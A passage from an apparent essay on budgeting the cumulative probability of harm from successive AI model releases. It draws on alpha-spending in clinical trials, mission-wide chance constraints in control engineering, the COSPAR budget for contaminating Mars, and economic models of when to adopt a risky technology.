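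*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) extends this to an infinite time horizon. In the model, the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of all future hazards, so it is above zero only if X is finite. If technology stopped advancing at a level with a constant hazard above zero, X would be infinite and catastrophe would eventually be certain. A permanent harm budget can therefore be kept only if the hazard falls over time.

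For a fixed period the arithmetic is simple. Let pₜ be the hazard in period t. The chance of getting through every period without harm is the product of the separate chances, so

total probability of harm = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The total is 1 − ∏(1 − pₜ), which is at most the sum of the pₜ. The sum approximates the total well only while the total is small.

| Hazard per period | Periods | Sum of the hazards | Total probability of harm |
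|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 0.996% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 6 | 7 | 117% | 72% |

The last row shows Russian roulette, with the cylinder spun again before each of seven pulls. The example comes from a dispute in the comments on *risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposes a budget for the risk of human extinction. A critic objected that such a budget depends on how people describe events. Seven pulls use seven sixths of a unit if they are counted separately, but only 72% of a unit if they are counted as one event. The proposer replied, correctly, that the discrepancy is negligible when the probabilities are small.

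A budget can also avoid the problem by counting −ln(1 − pₜ) for each period instead of pₜ. These amounts add up exactly, and a total of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A pull of the trigger then counts as 0.182 and seven pulls count as 1.276, and both descriptions give 72%. A 1% limit on the total probability of harm becomes a limit of 0.01005 on H.

A spending function can divide this total. Let F(t) be the cumulative probability of harm that the schedule permits by the end of period t. The hazard it permits in that period is then

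pₜ = (F(t) − F(t − 1)) / (1 − F(t − 1))

For example, spreading a total of 10% evenly over ten years permits a hazard of 1% in the first year and 1.1% in the tenth. The hazard rises slightly because each year's figure applies only if the earlier years passed without harm. Similarly, the alpha used at a look in a clinical trial is the probability of crossing the boundary for the first time at that look.

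The AI budget resembles alpha spending only in that formula. An allotment of harm has no test statistic, so it cannot be turned into a boundary. Instead, someone must estimate the hazard of running a given system for a given month and decide whether it fits within the allotment.

No published proposal appears to apply a clinical spending function directly to the probability of catastrophe. The LessWrong post on risk contracts may come closest. It proposes making extinction risk tradable, like carbon dioxide permits, and forbidding anyone to build an intelligent system without an allowance. Each person alive in 2016 might start with 10⁻¹⁵, for a total of about 7 in a million across some 7.4 billion people. An AI that builds another AI would pass on a fixed fraction of its own allowance, so a chain of successors could continue indefinitely without exceeding the original total. If each halving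 of the risk takes one unit of safety work, the work needed at each step grows linearly along the chain, and the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. The author offers the idea half in jest and includes no way to measure the risks, but the scheme does have a fixed total and a rule for dividing it over an open-ended schedule.

### Combining an error budget with a harm budget

Even a system that meets its safety standard can do harm, and a test can approve a system that does not meet it. A developer who wants to limit the total probability of harm has to cover both. Suppose the testing schedule allows a 0.01 chance of any wrong approval over ten years. Suppose also that the systems which do meet the standard have at most a 0.002 chance, all together and over the same ten years, of causing serious harm. Then

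P(harm) ≤ P(any wrong approval) + P(harm and no wrong approval) ≤ 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012

The bound holds whether or not the two risks are independent. It counts every wrong approval as harmful, which is pessimistic. If a wrongly approved system did harm only one time in ten, the total would be at most 0.003. But the developer would then be relying on an estimate of how dangerous the undetected failures are, and it knows less about those systems than about any others.

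The 0.002 has to cover all the compliant systems together. If the standard instead allows each of twenty releases a 0.002 chance of harm during its own period of use, those releases could contribute nearly 0.04, more than three times the supposed total. The bound also covers only systems that reached deployment through the gate, so it does not include harm during testing or from a stolen copy.

The 0.012 applies to the whole programme, as seen before the tests begin. The risk from a particular model that has just passed can be far higher, because it also depends on how many of the candidates are unsafe.

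The 0.01 follows from the design of the tests, provided they are valid, while the 0.002 is somebody's judgment. Their sum is usable, but it is only as reliable as that judgment.

### The objection from survived risk

The main philosophical objection to a harm budget is that a risk no longer matters once a person has survived it. The critic in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of driving to a cinema on Friday. Before the trip, the drive adds a small risk of death. After a safe return, that risk is in the past and gives the driver no reason to drive less next week. If the benefit of a trip outweighed its risk last week, it does so again this week. On this view, a person who refuses the next trip because a budget has run out is making a mistake.

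Standard economic models support the critic. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner chooses policy at each date t to maximise the expected value of the future from then on, weighting each future date s by Sₛ/Sₜ, the probability of surviving to s given survival to t. Hazards before t cancel out of this ratio, so they cannot affect the decision.

Years without harm are also evidence that the hazard is lower. Someone who thinks the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2% should put next year's probability of harm at 1%. After ten years without harm, they should lower it to 0.9%. A harm budget can reflect this small reduction by deducting less for later years, but the reduction is far too small to justify starting a new budget.

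If the budget is refilled after each survived period, the total risk can grow large even though the limit for each period stays low. A limit of 1% a year, renewed every year, permits a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests a limit of this kind for AI, under which regulators might require each company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Its example has three companies and a total risk of around 40%. Three companies at 1% a month do reach about 42% in 18 months, which is how long the dangerous period lasts in the example if development proceeds at full speed. But a slower pace lengthens the period, and over 30 months the same cap permits 60%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the same criticism of monthly caps and notes that a budget for the cumulative hazard would limit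 the total directly.

A forward-looking planner would not necessarily accept a 1% risk every year, because the value of the future depends on the dangers still to come. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner gains more from reducing today's hazard when the future is worth more. People who expect their successors to gamble the future away have less reason to protect it now, so a believable commitment to limit later risks would make caution today more worthwhile.

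### Keeping to a limit when the plan changes

Control engineers face a precise version of the refilling problem. They call a limit on the probability of failure a chance constraint. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes a constraint on each stage of a task from one on the whole mission. Engineers find the stage-by-stage kind easier to handle because it does not involve the probability of an entire path. For a car, though, they often care about the chance of a collision anywhere on the drive.

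*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) shows how a controller that keeps revising its plan can exceed a risk limit set for the whole drive. A car has two curves ahead, and its total probability of crashing must be at most 0.1. The best plan is to take the first curve fast, which uses the entire 0.1, and the second slowly enough to add no risk. If the car gets through the first curve, the controller plans again with a new limit of 0.1 and takes the second curve faster than first planned, using the entire 0.1 again. The overall probability of a crash is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly twice the limit, even though each plan met the limit in force when it was made.

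Economists and control theorists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because a planner who applied the same rule again later would abandon it. The remedy is to carry the unspent budget forward. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) describes a controller that keeps the remaining probability of completing the mission safely the same, on average, from one step to the next. In the car's original plan, that probability starts at 0.9. It becomes 1 if the car survives the first curve and 0 if it crashes, so the average is still 0.9. If the car survives, it must then take the second curve without risk.

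If the plan had instead put a risk of 0.05 on the first curve, a surviving car would need a probability of 0.9/0.95, or 0.947, of getting safely through the second. It could take a risk of 0.053 there, slightly more than an even share of the budget. Under a fixed total, then, surviving the first curve does raise the risk allowed on the second, but by far less than a full refill would.

This mathematics shows how to keep a limit over a whole mission. The critic could accept all of it and still see no reason to keep the limit after the first curve ends, because the reasons for doing so are moral and political.

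A harm budget may be a public promise. Suppose an operator tells a city that the chance of a disaster over ten years is at most 1%, then runs for nine years at 0.1% each. If the operator then resets the budget and takes a 1% risk in the tenth year, the people who agreed at the start faced a total risk of 1.9%. They can fairly say the operator broke the agreement, even if no disaster occurs and the last year's risk was worth taking by itself.

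Fairness between generations is a similar reason to limit total risk. A yearly limit of 1% allows a 39% chance of catastrophe within fifty years, and people born late in that period have no say in the early decisions. A total for the whole century partly protects them. But if the first generation uses nine tenths of it, later generations must either accept far stricter limits or exceed the total, so fairness also depends on how the schedule divides the budget.

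The LessWrong post describes the problem of many people acting separately. Each might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world in return for a large personal gain. If a thousand people took that risk, the chance of destruction would be about 63%. A shared budget makes each of them answerable for part of the total.

The most practical reason to keep a running total is probably that people who want to go ahead are poor judges of whether the next step is worth the risk. The AI Futures Project warns that risk assessment is subjective and that companies will press assessors to find their systems safe. If the budget resets every month, a company has to persuade assessors only about the coming month, and its earlier risks are ignored. A running total includes those earlier risks, but the company can still argue for a lower estimate of the next one, and a tight budget gives it more reason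 to try.

The critic's argument is persuasive when one person is deciding about their own life, exposes nobody else to the risk, and has no promise to keep. Frontier AI meets none of those conditions. A fixed total can still forbid a late step whose benefits clearly exceed its risks. Having some of the budget left is also not, by itself, a reason to take a risk.

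## Setting the total, the end date and the clock

Dividing a budget requires a total, an end date, and a clock to measure progress through the schedule. In a clinical trial, alpha is usually set at 0.05 by convention, the trial is designed to end after a planned number of patients or deaths, and the information fraction measures progress. AI developers have no comparable conventions, and a series of models has no planned last member. Space scientists faced the same choices in the 1960s, when they tried to limit the chance of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth. They rationed the allowed risk for nearly two decades before abandoning the budget.

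### The total

The size of an error budget sometimes follows from a limit that people already accept. Sun and colleagues want an AI system that analyses drug studies to have at most a 5% chance of a false positive in any future study. Their gate allows a probability δ, over its whole lifetime, of ever deploying a version that breaks the gate's standard. In the worst case, such a version is wrong every time. Versions that meet the standard are wrong at a rate of at most α′, so the limit for each study is

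α = δ + (1 − δ)α′ = 0.05

The chosen lifetime error budget, δ, is 0.005, which makes α′ 0.0452. A δ of 0.02 would require a stricter α′ of 0.0306, and a δ of 0.05 would require an α′ of 0, which no useful version could meet. A larger δ lets the developer approve versions with less certainty, but each version must then meet a stricter standard.

A developer can also derive an error budget from a harm budget, but someone has to judge how much total harm is tolerable.

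In 2024, frontier AI companies did not seem to make that judgment explicitly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that they did not appear to use risk thresholds when deciding whether to develop or deploy a system. Companies that had defined what would be too risky to release used capability thresholds, which might, for example, rule out releasing a model that can give real help with making a biological weapon.

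A capability threshold cannot serve as a budget, because it only passes or fails each model and doesn't assign an amount of risk that can be added up. If twenty models all fall just below the threshold, all twenty pass, even if running them all is twenty times as risky as running one.

A numerical limit may also lack a total, as the AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month does. A total of 1% over ten years, divided evenly, would allow a company about 0.008% a month, or 1/120 of that cap.

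### The clock

A good clock advances when the budget is being used. The information fraction does this well for one frozen model tested in stages, but it requires a planned total of evidence, which a developer who keeps releasing new models does not have.

For a series of models, the obvious clock is the number of tests. Wu and colleagues count every confirmation test that the developer opens, including tests that the candidate fails. Counting only approvals would be a serious mistake. If the first allotment is 0.025 and the clock moves only after an approval, a developer could try fifty unsafe candidates at 0.025 each, and the chance that at least one passes is up to 72%. The closed version of alpha-spending advances the clock only after failures, which is safe.

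A harm budget needs a clock that follows exposure to the hazard. If the danger comes from individual uses of a system, the clock should count uses. Suppose each use carries a one in a billion chance of serious harm and the total budget is 1%, enough for about 10 million uses. At a million uses a year, the budget lasts ten years. If use starts at that rate and doubles every year, the budget runs out in the fourth year. Calendar time suits dangers that continue whether or not anyone uses the system, such as the theft of a stored model.

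Calendar time is also the easiest clock to explain and the hardest to manipulate, so a developer may want to use it for an error budget. Suppose a developer sets a total of 0.05 for five years, expects four updates a year, and so tests each update at an alpha of 0.0025. The developer ships four updates a year for the first two years, then one a month in the third year and one a week in the fourth and fifth.

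| Year | Updates tested | Alpha used in the year | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 52 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The budget runs out after three years. If the tests are independent and every update is exactly at the limit of what is unsafe, the chance of at least one wrong approval could be 27% by the end of the fifth year.

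Clinical trials can spend alpha by date because the date fixes the cumulative amount, however many times the committee looks at the data. An AI developer can do the same by capping alpha at 0.01 a year and dividing it among that year's updates. With 52 updates, each gets an alpha of about 0.00019. If a model must fail on fewer than 1 task in 100, each test then needs 852 tasks without a failure, compared with 597 if there are four updates with an alpha of 0.0025 each. Keeping the yearly risk constant therefore raises the year's testing from about 2,400 tasks to about 44,000. The developer also has to know the number of updates in advance to divide the alpha equally. Otherwise, each successive update has to get less alpha, or releases have to stop when the year's alpha runs out.

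The developer has to specify which changes trigger a new test, whichever clock it uses. One option is to wait until a model's training compute or measured capabilities have grown by a set amount. This saves a lot of testing, but it can miss dangerous changes that involve no growth. For example, Sun and colleagues cite a jump in an agent's error rate after a switch to a smaller model. Their gate treats every proposed change to the system as an update, including edits to prompts, new skills and redesigned workflows. That seems the safer default, although the number of updates rises quickly.

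### Schedules with no end date

An error budget may have to last as long as the developer keeps releasing models. It must then be split into an endless sequence of allotments that add up to a finite total. The table gives the share of the total that each of three common sequences assigns to test k.

| | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 6/(π²k²) | 2⁻ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 50% | 60.8% | 50% |
| Test 2 | 16.7% | 15.2% | 25% |
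| Test 3 | 8.3% | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Test 10 | 0.91% | 0.61% | 0.098% |
| Left after test 10 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 0.098% |

Wu and colleagues use the first sequence in their numerical experiments, and Sun and colleagues use the second. The first adds up to 1 because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so each term cancels part of the next. The second adds up to 1 because the sum of 1/k² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6. The third gives each test half of what is left.

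The difference between the sequences grows with the number of tests. Suppose the total budget is 0.05 and a model must complete all its tasks without a failure to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100. The tenth test needs 766 tasks under the first sequence and 988 under the third, and the hundredth needs 1,216 and 7,195. The number of tasks depends on the logarithm of alpha, so the third sequence, which halves alpha at each test, adds about 69 tasks every time, while the first adds fewer and fewer. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for their own gate, which needs an amount of simulated data that grows only with the logarithm of the update number.

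Approvals can still stall when growth is slow, because a good model that fails on 1 task in 1,000 has only a 30% chance of completing 1,216 tasks without a failure.

Every open-ended schedule has to shrink, whatever its formula. The proof takes two lines:

Let Sₖ be the sum of the first k allotments, and let these sums approach a finite total S. The kth allotment is Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁, and both terms approach S, so the allotment approaches S − S = 0.

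If the total is 0.05, at most 50 tests can have an alpha of 0.001 or more, wherever they fall in the schedule. The schedule must also have assigned 90% of the total by some test, leaving 10% for the endless series of tests after it. A developer can postpone the large allotments, for example to tests 501 to 550, but not forever, so choosing where to put them effectively sets a horizon.

An O'Brien-Fleming schedule needs a fixed end because its formula uses the fraction of the planned total completed so far. In an endless series, that fraction is always zero, so the formula never releases any alpha. A developer who plans exactly 20 updates can use the schedule and still have about 89% of a 0.05 alpha budget after the tenth, but would have none left for a twenty-first.

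Wu and colleagues describe two simpler schedules for a declared maximum of K tests. The first divides the budget equally, and the second gives test k a share of 1/(kH), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With 20 tests, the second schedule gives 28% of the budget to the first test and 1.4% to the last, compared with 5% for every test under equal division. The second schedule needs a maximum because H grows without limit as K grows.

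If a developer starts a new five-year schedule with the same total every five years, the lifetime sum grows without limit. It is probably better to spend most of the budget over a declared horizon and keep the rest in reserve. For example, the developer could divide 0.04 of a 0.05 total among the first 20 updates in any way, then divide the remaining 0.01 among later updates by the 1/(k(k + 1)) rule, with k starting at 1 for the twenty-first update. That update would have an alpha of 0.005, and the lifetime total would still be 0.05. This works only if the developer doesn't spend the reserve during the first 20 updates.

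### The budget for contaminating Mars

Even before the first planetary missions, scientists worried that a spacecraft could carry microbes to Mars, where they might multiply and ruin the search for native life. In October 1959, NASA ordered the sterilisation of any payload that might hit a celestial body. NASA's history *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) recounts that the agency soon found killing every microbe prohibitively difficult, and that harsh treatment could damage the equipment. Its scientists began to ask how large a chance of contamination they could accept.

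Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman started from the experiments biologists would need to complete, before contamination became likely, to settle whether Mars had life. They set the required probability of meeting this goal at 0.999, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination, according to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967). They imagined a programme of 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*. Dividing the 1 in 1,000 equally among the 90 missions would allow each a contamination risk of about 1 in 90,000.

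The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) adopted its first numerical limits in 1964. A lander had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident. According to Sagan and colleagues, a study group reached the lander figure by having each member present give a best estimate of every quantity in the model, then discussing the results until the group settled on a value. For sixty landers at that limit, the chances of carrying an organism would add up to 6 in 1,000, so the limit is compatible with a total of 1 in 1,000 only if most organisms aboard never escape or never multiply.

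In May 1966, a COSPAR subcommittee recommended that the total probability of contaminating a planet of biological interest be no more than 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration. Histories differ on when COSPAR formally agreed to this limit. Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, dates it to 1964, and the National Academies date it to 1969. NASA adopted the limit in a policy directive of September 1967.

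Planners defined the period in two ways. Some counted spacecraft or experiments, while COSPAR in 1969 also used a span of years, from 1968 to 1988. The two measures would agree only if missions flew at the expected pace. The United States landed only two spacecraft on Mars by 1988, so by mission count the programme had barely begun when the calendar period ended.

COSPAR divided the total among nations, giving the United States and the Soviet Union 4.4 in 10,000 each and all other countries together 1.2 in 10,000. NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions, according to their type and how many similar missions he expected. Hall says the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. A flyby with reliable guidance could often meet its limit without the expensive decontamination that a lander would need anyway. Mariner 4, which flew past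 Mars in 1965, had an allotment of 4.5 in 100,000.

The officer could revise the shares of future missions as new data came in. The two Viking missions, which landed in 1976, at first had shares of 7.2 in 100,000 each. After several successful Mariner flights, their combined share rose from 14.4 to 20 in 100,000, or 45% of the American total. A consulting company kept a running estimate of the probability that past missions had contaminated each planet, so the officer could tell how much of the budget those missions had actually used.

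*New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* estimates the probability of contamination at 6 in a million for each Viking lander, about a seventeenth of what each was allowed. By that estimate, the two landers together used under 3% of the American share.

### Why the space agencies gave up the Mars budget

The estimates were the weakest part of the system. NASA calculated a mission's risk by multiplying the number of microbes aboard at launch by the probabilities that a microbe would survive the journey, reach the surface, escape from the spacecraft and grow on the planet. Engineers could study most of these probabilities in the laboratory. But nobody knew the probability of growth, and estimates published between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude, according to the National Academies.

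In 1962, L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out how much the probability of growth mattered. He considered growth on Mars almost certain if a microbe got out, so his limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of contamination was also the limit on the chance of releasing a microbe. For Venus, he put the chance of suitable conditions at 1 in 1,000, so the same limit allowed a 1 in 10 chance of releasing microbes into its atmosphere. By 1970, a board of the US National Academy of Sciences had recommended a growth probability of 1 in 10,000 for Mars. A 1978 report lowered it to between 1 in 10 million and less than 1 in 10 billion, depending on the region. Each revision changed how thoroughly NASA had to clean a spacecraft, although the contamination budget stayed at 1 in 1,000.

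The calculation also depended on whether the microbes would grow independently of one another. The Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975) compares two assumptions about a crash that releases N microbes, each with a probability p of growing. If they grow independently, the probability of contamination is about Np. If conditions on the planet suit either all of them or none, it is p. With a million microbes and a p of 1 in 10 million, the first assumption gives about 10% and the second 1 in 10 million.

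The allotments also depended on a forecast of how many missions would fly. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) lists this dependence and the uncertain growth probability as inherent weaknesses of the method. If the officer expected 44 equal American missions, each could be allotted a risk of 1 in 100,000. If only 11 flew, each could have had four times as much, and NASA would have paid for stricter cleaning than the total required. An AI developer who divides a fixed budget by a forecast number of updates runs the opposite risk, because updates may come faster than planned.

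The Stanford Research Institute also objected to setting any maximum probability. A limit of 1 in 1,000 rests on an unstated judgment that a lower risk would cost too much and that a higher one would not be worth the gain. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, tried to weigh both sides by counting the data scientists would fail to collect as well as the harm from contamination. They concluded that the quarantine requirements might be too strict if meeting them delayed the programme.

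A fixed limit can also discourage measurement. Suppose a mission has an estimated risk of 0.9 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000. Another measurement might raise the estimate to 2 in 10,000, which would rule out the flight, so a planner who wants to fly has a reason not to take the measurement. The Stanford Research Institute proposed replacing the limit with a penalty for contamination, much as safety engineers put a value on a human life when deciding whether seat belts are worth their cost. Planners would choose the strategy with the best expected result after subtracting the penalty multiplied by the probability of contamination. Before an international body agreed on a value, they could adjust the penalty until the best strategy also met the existing probability limit.

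This would make the trade-off explicit and remove the incentive to avoid measurement. But it would not keep the total risk below any particular figure, because a valuable enough mission could always justify more risk. It would also require agreement on a value for the harm, which is no easier to reach for a catastrophe caused by AI than for the contamination of a planet.

By 1981, according to Barengoltz and colleagues, the very small growth probabilities had severely strained the method, and every new flight project had to negotiate special requirements and would often seek waivers. They proposed a basic policy that did not refer to the probability of contamination. NASA proposed a new approach to COSPAR in 1982, and in 1984 COSPAR replaced the general probability limit with categories based on the type of mission and its target. Venus and the Moon eventually fell into the category with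 the fewest requirements, while landers on Mars had the strictest rules of any outbound mission.

Under the rules that followed in the 1990s, a Mars lander without instruments to look for life could carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, with no more than 300 per square metre. These limits replaced a probability that nobody can measure with a count that engineers can check before launch. An AI company makes a similar substitution when it tests a model for a dangerous capability.

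COSPAR kept some probabilities for individual missions. By the early 2000s, a Mars orbiter that did not meet the cleanliness standard had to have at least a 99% chance of staying in orbit for 20 years after launch, and a 95% chance of staying there for 50. The National Academies note that these periods restart with each mission. An agency can therefore launch any number of orbiters, each meeting these requirements, and the rules do not limit the overall chance that at least one will fall.

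## Spending early or spending late

A developer who has set the total budget, the end date and how to measure time still has to decide how fast to spend the budget. Clinical trials often use the O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function, which saves most of the budget for late in the trial. This is cautious for approving a new AI model, but using the same function to decide when to withdraw a running system lets a bad system run longer. The best schedule for a harm budget depends on when the danger is greatest and on what people learn along the way.

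### Approving a model and withdrawing one

Suppose a safety standard allows a model to fail on at most 10% of difficult prompts, and the developer tests 4,000 prompts a week for five weeks. A model exactly at the limit would fail on about 400 of them each week. Before release, the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, so alpha limits the chance of approving an unsafe model. After release, the developer can run the same test on the deployed model with the null hypothesis that it is safe. Alpha then limits the chance of a false alarm that takes a safe model offline.

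Both tests have a one-sided alpha of 0.05 and a first look when the information fraction is 0.2. At that look, the test statistic must reach about 4.2 with the O'Brien-Fleming type and about 2.2 with the Pocock type. The table converts these boundaries into numbers of failures.

| Decision after the first week | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new model | 319 failures or fewer | 358 or fewer |
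| Withdraw a running system | 481 failures or more | 442 or more |

A good model that fails on 8.5% of prompts has a 12% chance of approval after the first week under O'Brien-Fleming, compared with 85% under Pocock. The stricter O'Brien-Fleming boundary causes little delay, because the same model passes by the second week about 96% of the time.

Suppose a running system fails on 11.5% of prompts. The Pocock type raises the alarm at the first look 82% of the time, but the O'Brien-Fleming type does so only 15% of the time. With weekly looks, the O'Brien-Fleming type therefore leaves most such systems in use for an extra week. If the looks were three months apart, the delay would be three months.

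A developer therefore needs two spending functions, a back-loaded one for approvals and a front-loaded one for alarms. Their alphas can differ. With the Pocock type, raising the alarm's alpha to 0.2 lowers the first boundary to 430 failures, and the alarm catches the bad system 93% of the time. But up to one in five systems that meet the standard would trigger an alarm at some point in the five weeks.

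### How trials treat signs of harm

Trialists usually ask for less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. In *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) recommend this when a new therapy is compared with an established one. They add that trial plans include asymmetrical boundaries less often than they should, although most monitoring committees apply some asymmetry in practice.

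Their example is MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol for heart failure. To stop for benefit at an interim look, its committee needed a difference in survival of 3.5 standard errors (a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005). To stop for harm, it needed 2.6 standard errors at the start (a p-value of about 0.009) and 2.3 by the end. The trial's organisers were worried about harm because doctors had avoided beta-blockers in heart failure for fear of making it worse. The trial crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through.

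In *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit*, Pocock explains why the boundary for benefit has to be so strict, though he calls stopping for harm "another matter". Trials that stop early for benefit tend to stop when chance has exaggerated the treatment's effect. In a review he discusses, the median number of events at stopping was 66. With 66 events, a trial reaches a p-value of 0.001 only if they split at least 46 to 20 between the control and treatment groups. That is a risk reduction of 57% or more, which he considers implausible for most treatments. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, also for heart failure, the fourth interim analysis showed 24% fewer deaths and crossed the boundary. The committee continued anyway, and the final reduction was 9%, with a p-value of 0.055.

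An AI developer who approves a model after one excellent week of tests takes the same risk that the results were partly luck. With more data, the model will probably look somewhat less safe.

The PROMISE trial shows how a strict harm boundary can keep patients on a harmful drug for longer. It tested milrinone in patients with advanced heart failure, using O'Brien-Fleming boundaries that were equally strict for benefit and harm. The results moved steadily toward the harm boundary, and by the time they crossed it, 168 of 561 patients on the drug had died, compared with 127 of 527 on placebo. The committee had a reason to wait, because milrinone improved heart function and the ability to exercise, and some patients might have accepted a higher risk of death for these benefits. DeMets and colleagues say that without such benefits the trial would not have continued for so long.

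In the CONSENSUS-II trial, by contrast, the committee stopped on weak evidence of harm. Patients received enalapril or placebo soon after a heart attack, and when the trial stopped, six-month mortality was 11.0% on the drug and 10.2% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26). Doctors did not routinely use the drug this way, so patients had nothing to gain from more certainty. The right threshold for an alarm therefore depends on how much people would gain from an AI system if it turned out to be safe.

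An alarm can also be too sensitive. Early in the ISIS-I trial of atenolol, deaths were running against the drug by two standard deviations. The committee let the trial continue, and by the end, with 16,000 patients, the drug had reduced mortality by 15%. Even a front-loaded schedule would not have stopped the trial on that early noise, because the Pocock-type boundaries for five looks are all above 2.

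Medicine also has a reason for reluctance to stop early that mostly doesn't apply to AI. DeMets and colleagues point out that a trial rarely gets a second chance, and that stopping one by mistake may permanently damage a promising treatment's reputation. An AI developer can usually take a system offline, investigate for a week and restore it. A false alarm then does fairly little harm, unless a hospital or a power grid has come to depend on the system. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model, so the developer has to rely entirely on the approval test.

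### Dividing a harm budget among three phases

Under a harm budget, the total danger is fixed, and the developer decides how much of it to accept in each phase. The following example is illustrative.

A developer plans three phases: internal use, limited release and wide release. An amount of deployment x brings a benefit of √x, so the first users bring more benefit than later ones. Each unit of deployment carries a risk of 4 in internal use, 2 in the limited release and 1 in the wide release, because safeguards improve between phases. The developer wants to

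maximise √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, subject to 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = B

where B is the harm budget, small enough that risks simply add.

The best division of the risk budget gives every phase the same marginal benefit per unit of risk. Otherwise, the developer could gain by moving some risk from one phase to another. The marginal benefit of deployment is 1/(2√x), and each unit of deployment carries a risk of r, so the marginal benefit per unit of risk is 1/(2r√x). This is equal across phases when x is proportional to 1/r², which makes the budget used in each phase, rx, proportional to 1/r.

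| Phase | Risk per unit of deployment | Relative deployment | Share of the harm budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 4 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Limited release | 2 | 4 | 2/7 |
| Wide release | 1 | 16 | 4/7 |

If the order of risk is the opposite, with wide release the most dangerous phase per unit, the shares reverse to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The benefit is the same in both cases, so the shape of the schedule depends only on whether the developer expects the system to become safer or more dangerous.

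An unequal split based on a wrong guess about the direction of the risks loses 14% of the achievable benefit. Dividing the budget equally among the phases loses only 4% in either direction. If these two directions are the only possibilities, a developer should choose the unequal split only if at least 74% confident about the direction.

The result also depends on how quickly the benefit of each additional unit of deployment diminishes. If every unit brings the same benefit, the whole budget should go to the least risky phase. If the benefit is the logarithm of x, which flattens faster than the square root, each phase should get a third of the budget regardless of its risk.

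The example assumes that nothing the developer does in one phase changes the risk in the next. Most of the argument about timing concerns that assumption.

### Waiting for safety knowledge

The economic case for spending late comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't go back. The planner starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming and lowers it for as long as none arrives:

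dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. When disaster strikes, half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times what those stuck sectors produce.

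Suppose the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. With these rates, the paper's formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, because the gain from a slightly better technology is too small to justify the risk. A harm budget that followed this path would be spent mostly in the later years.

The planner takes longer to adopt the new technology fully when it improves faster. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the first sector switches after about 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60. A fast-improving technology can do more harm, because the damage grows with its capabilities. A planner who expects rapid growth also loses little by waiting, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

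Acemoglu and Lensman find that private companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A company that sets its own schedule will therefore tend to spend early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could allow the technology in low-risk sectors immediately and restrict it elsewhere until a set date.

Their planner limits the size of a loss rather than its probability, since a disaster is equally likely however many sectors have switched. Waiting helps because they assume that knowledge grows with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also note that some experimentation may be worthwhile if early use helps society learn.

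### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. Its model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals adoption in that period as a share of full adoption, so nothing is learned if there is no adoption.

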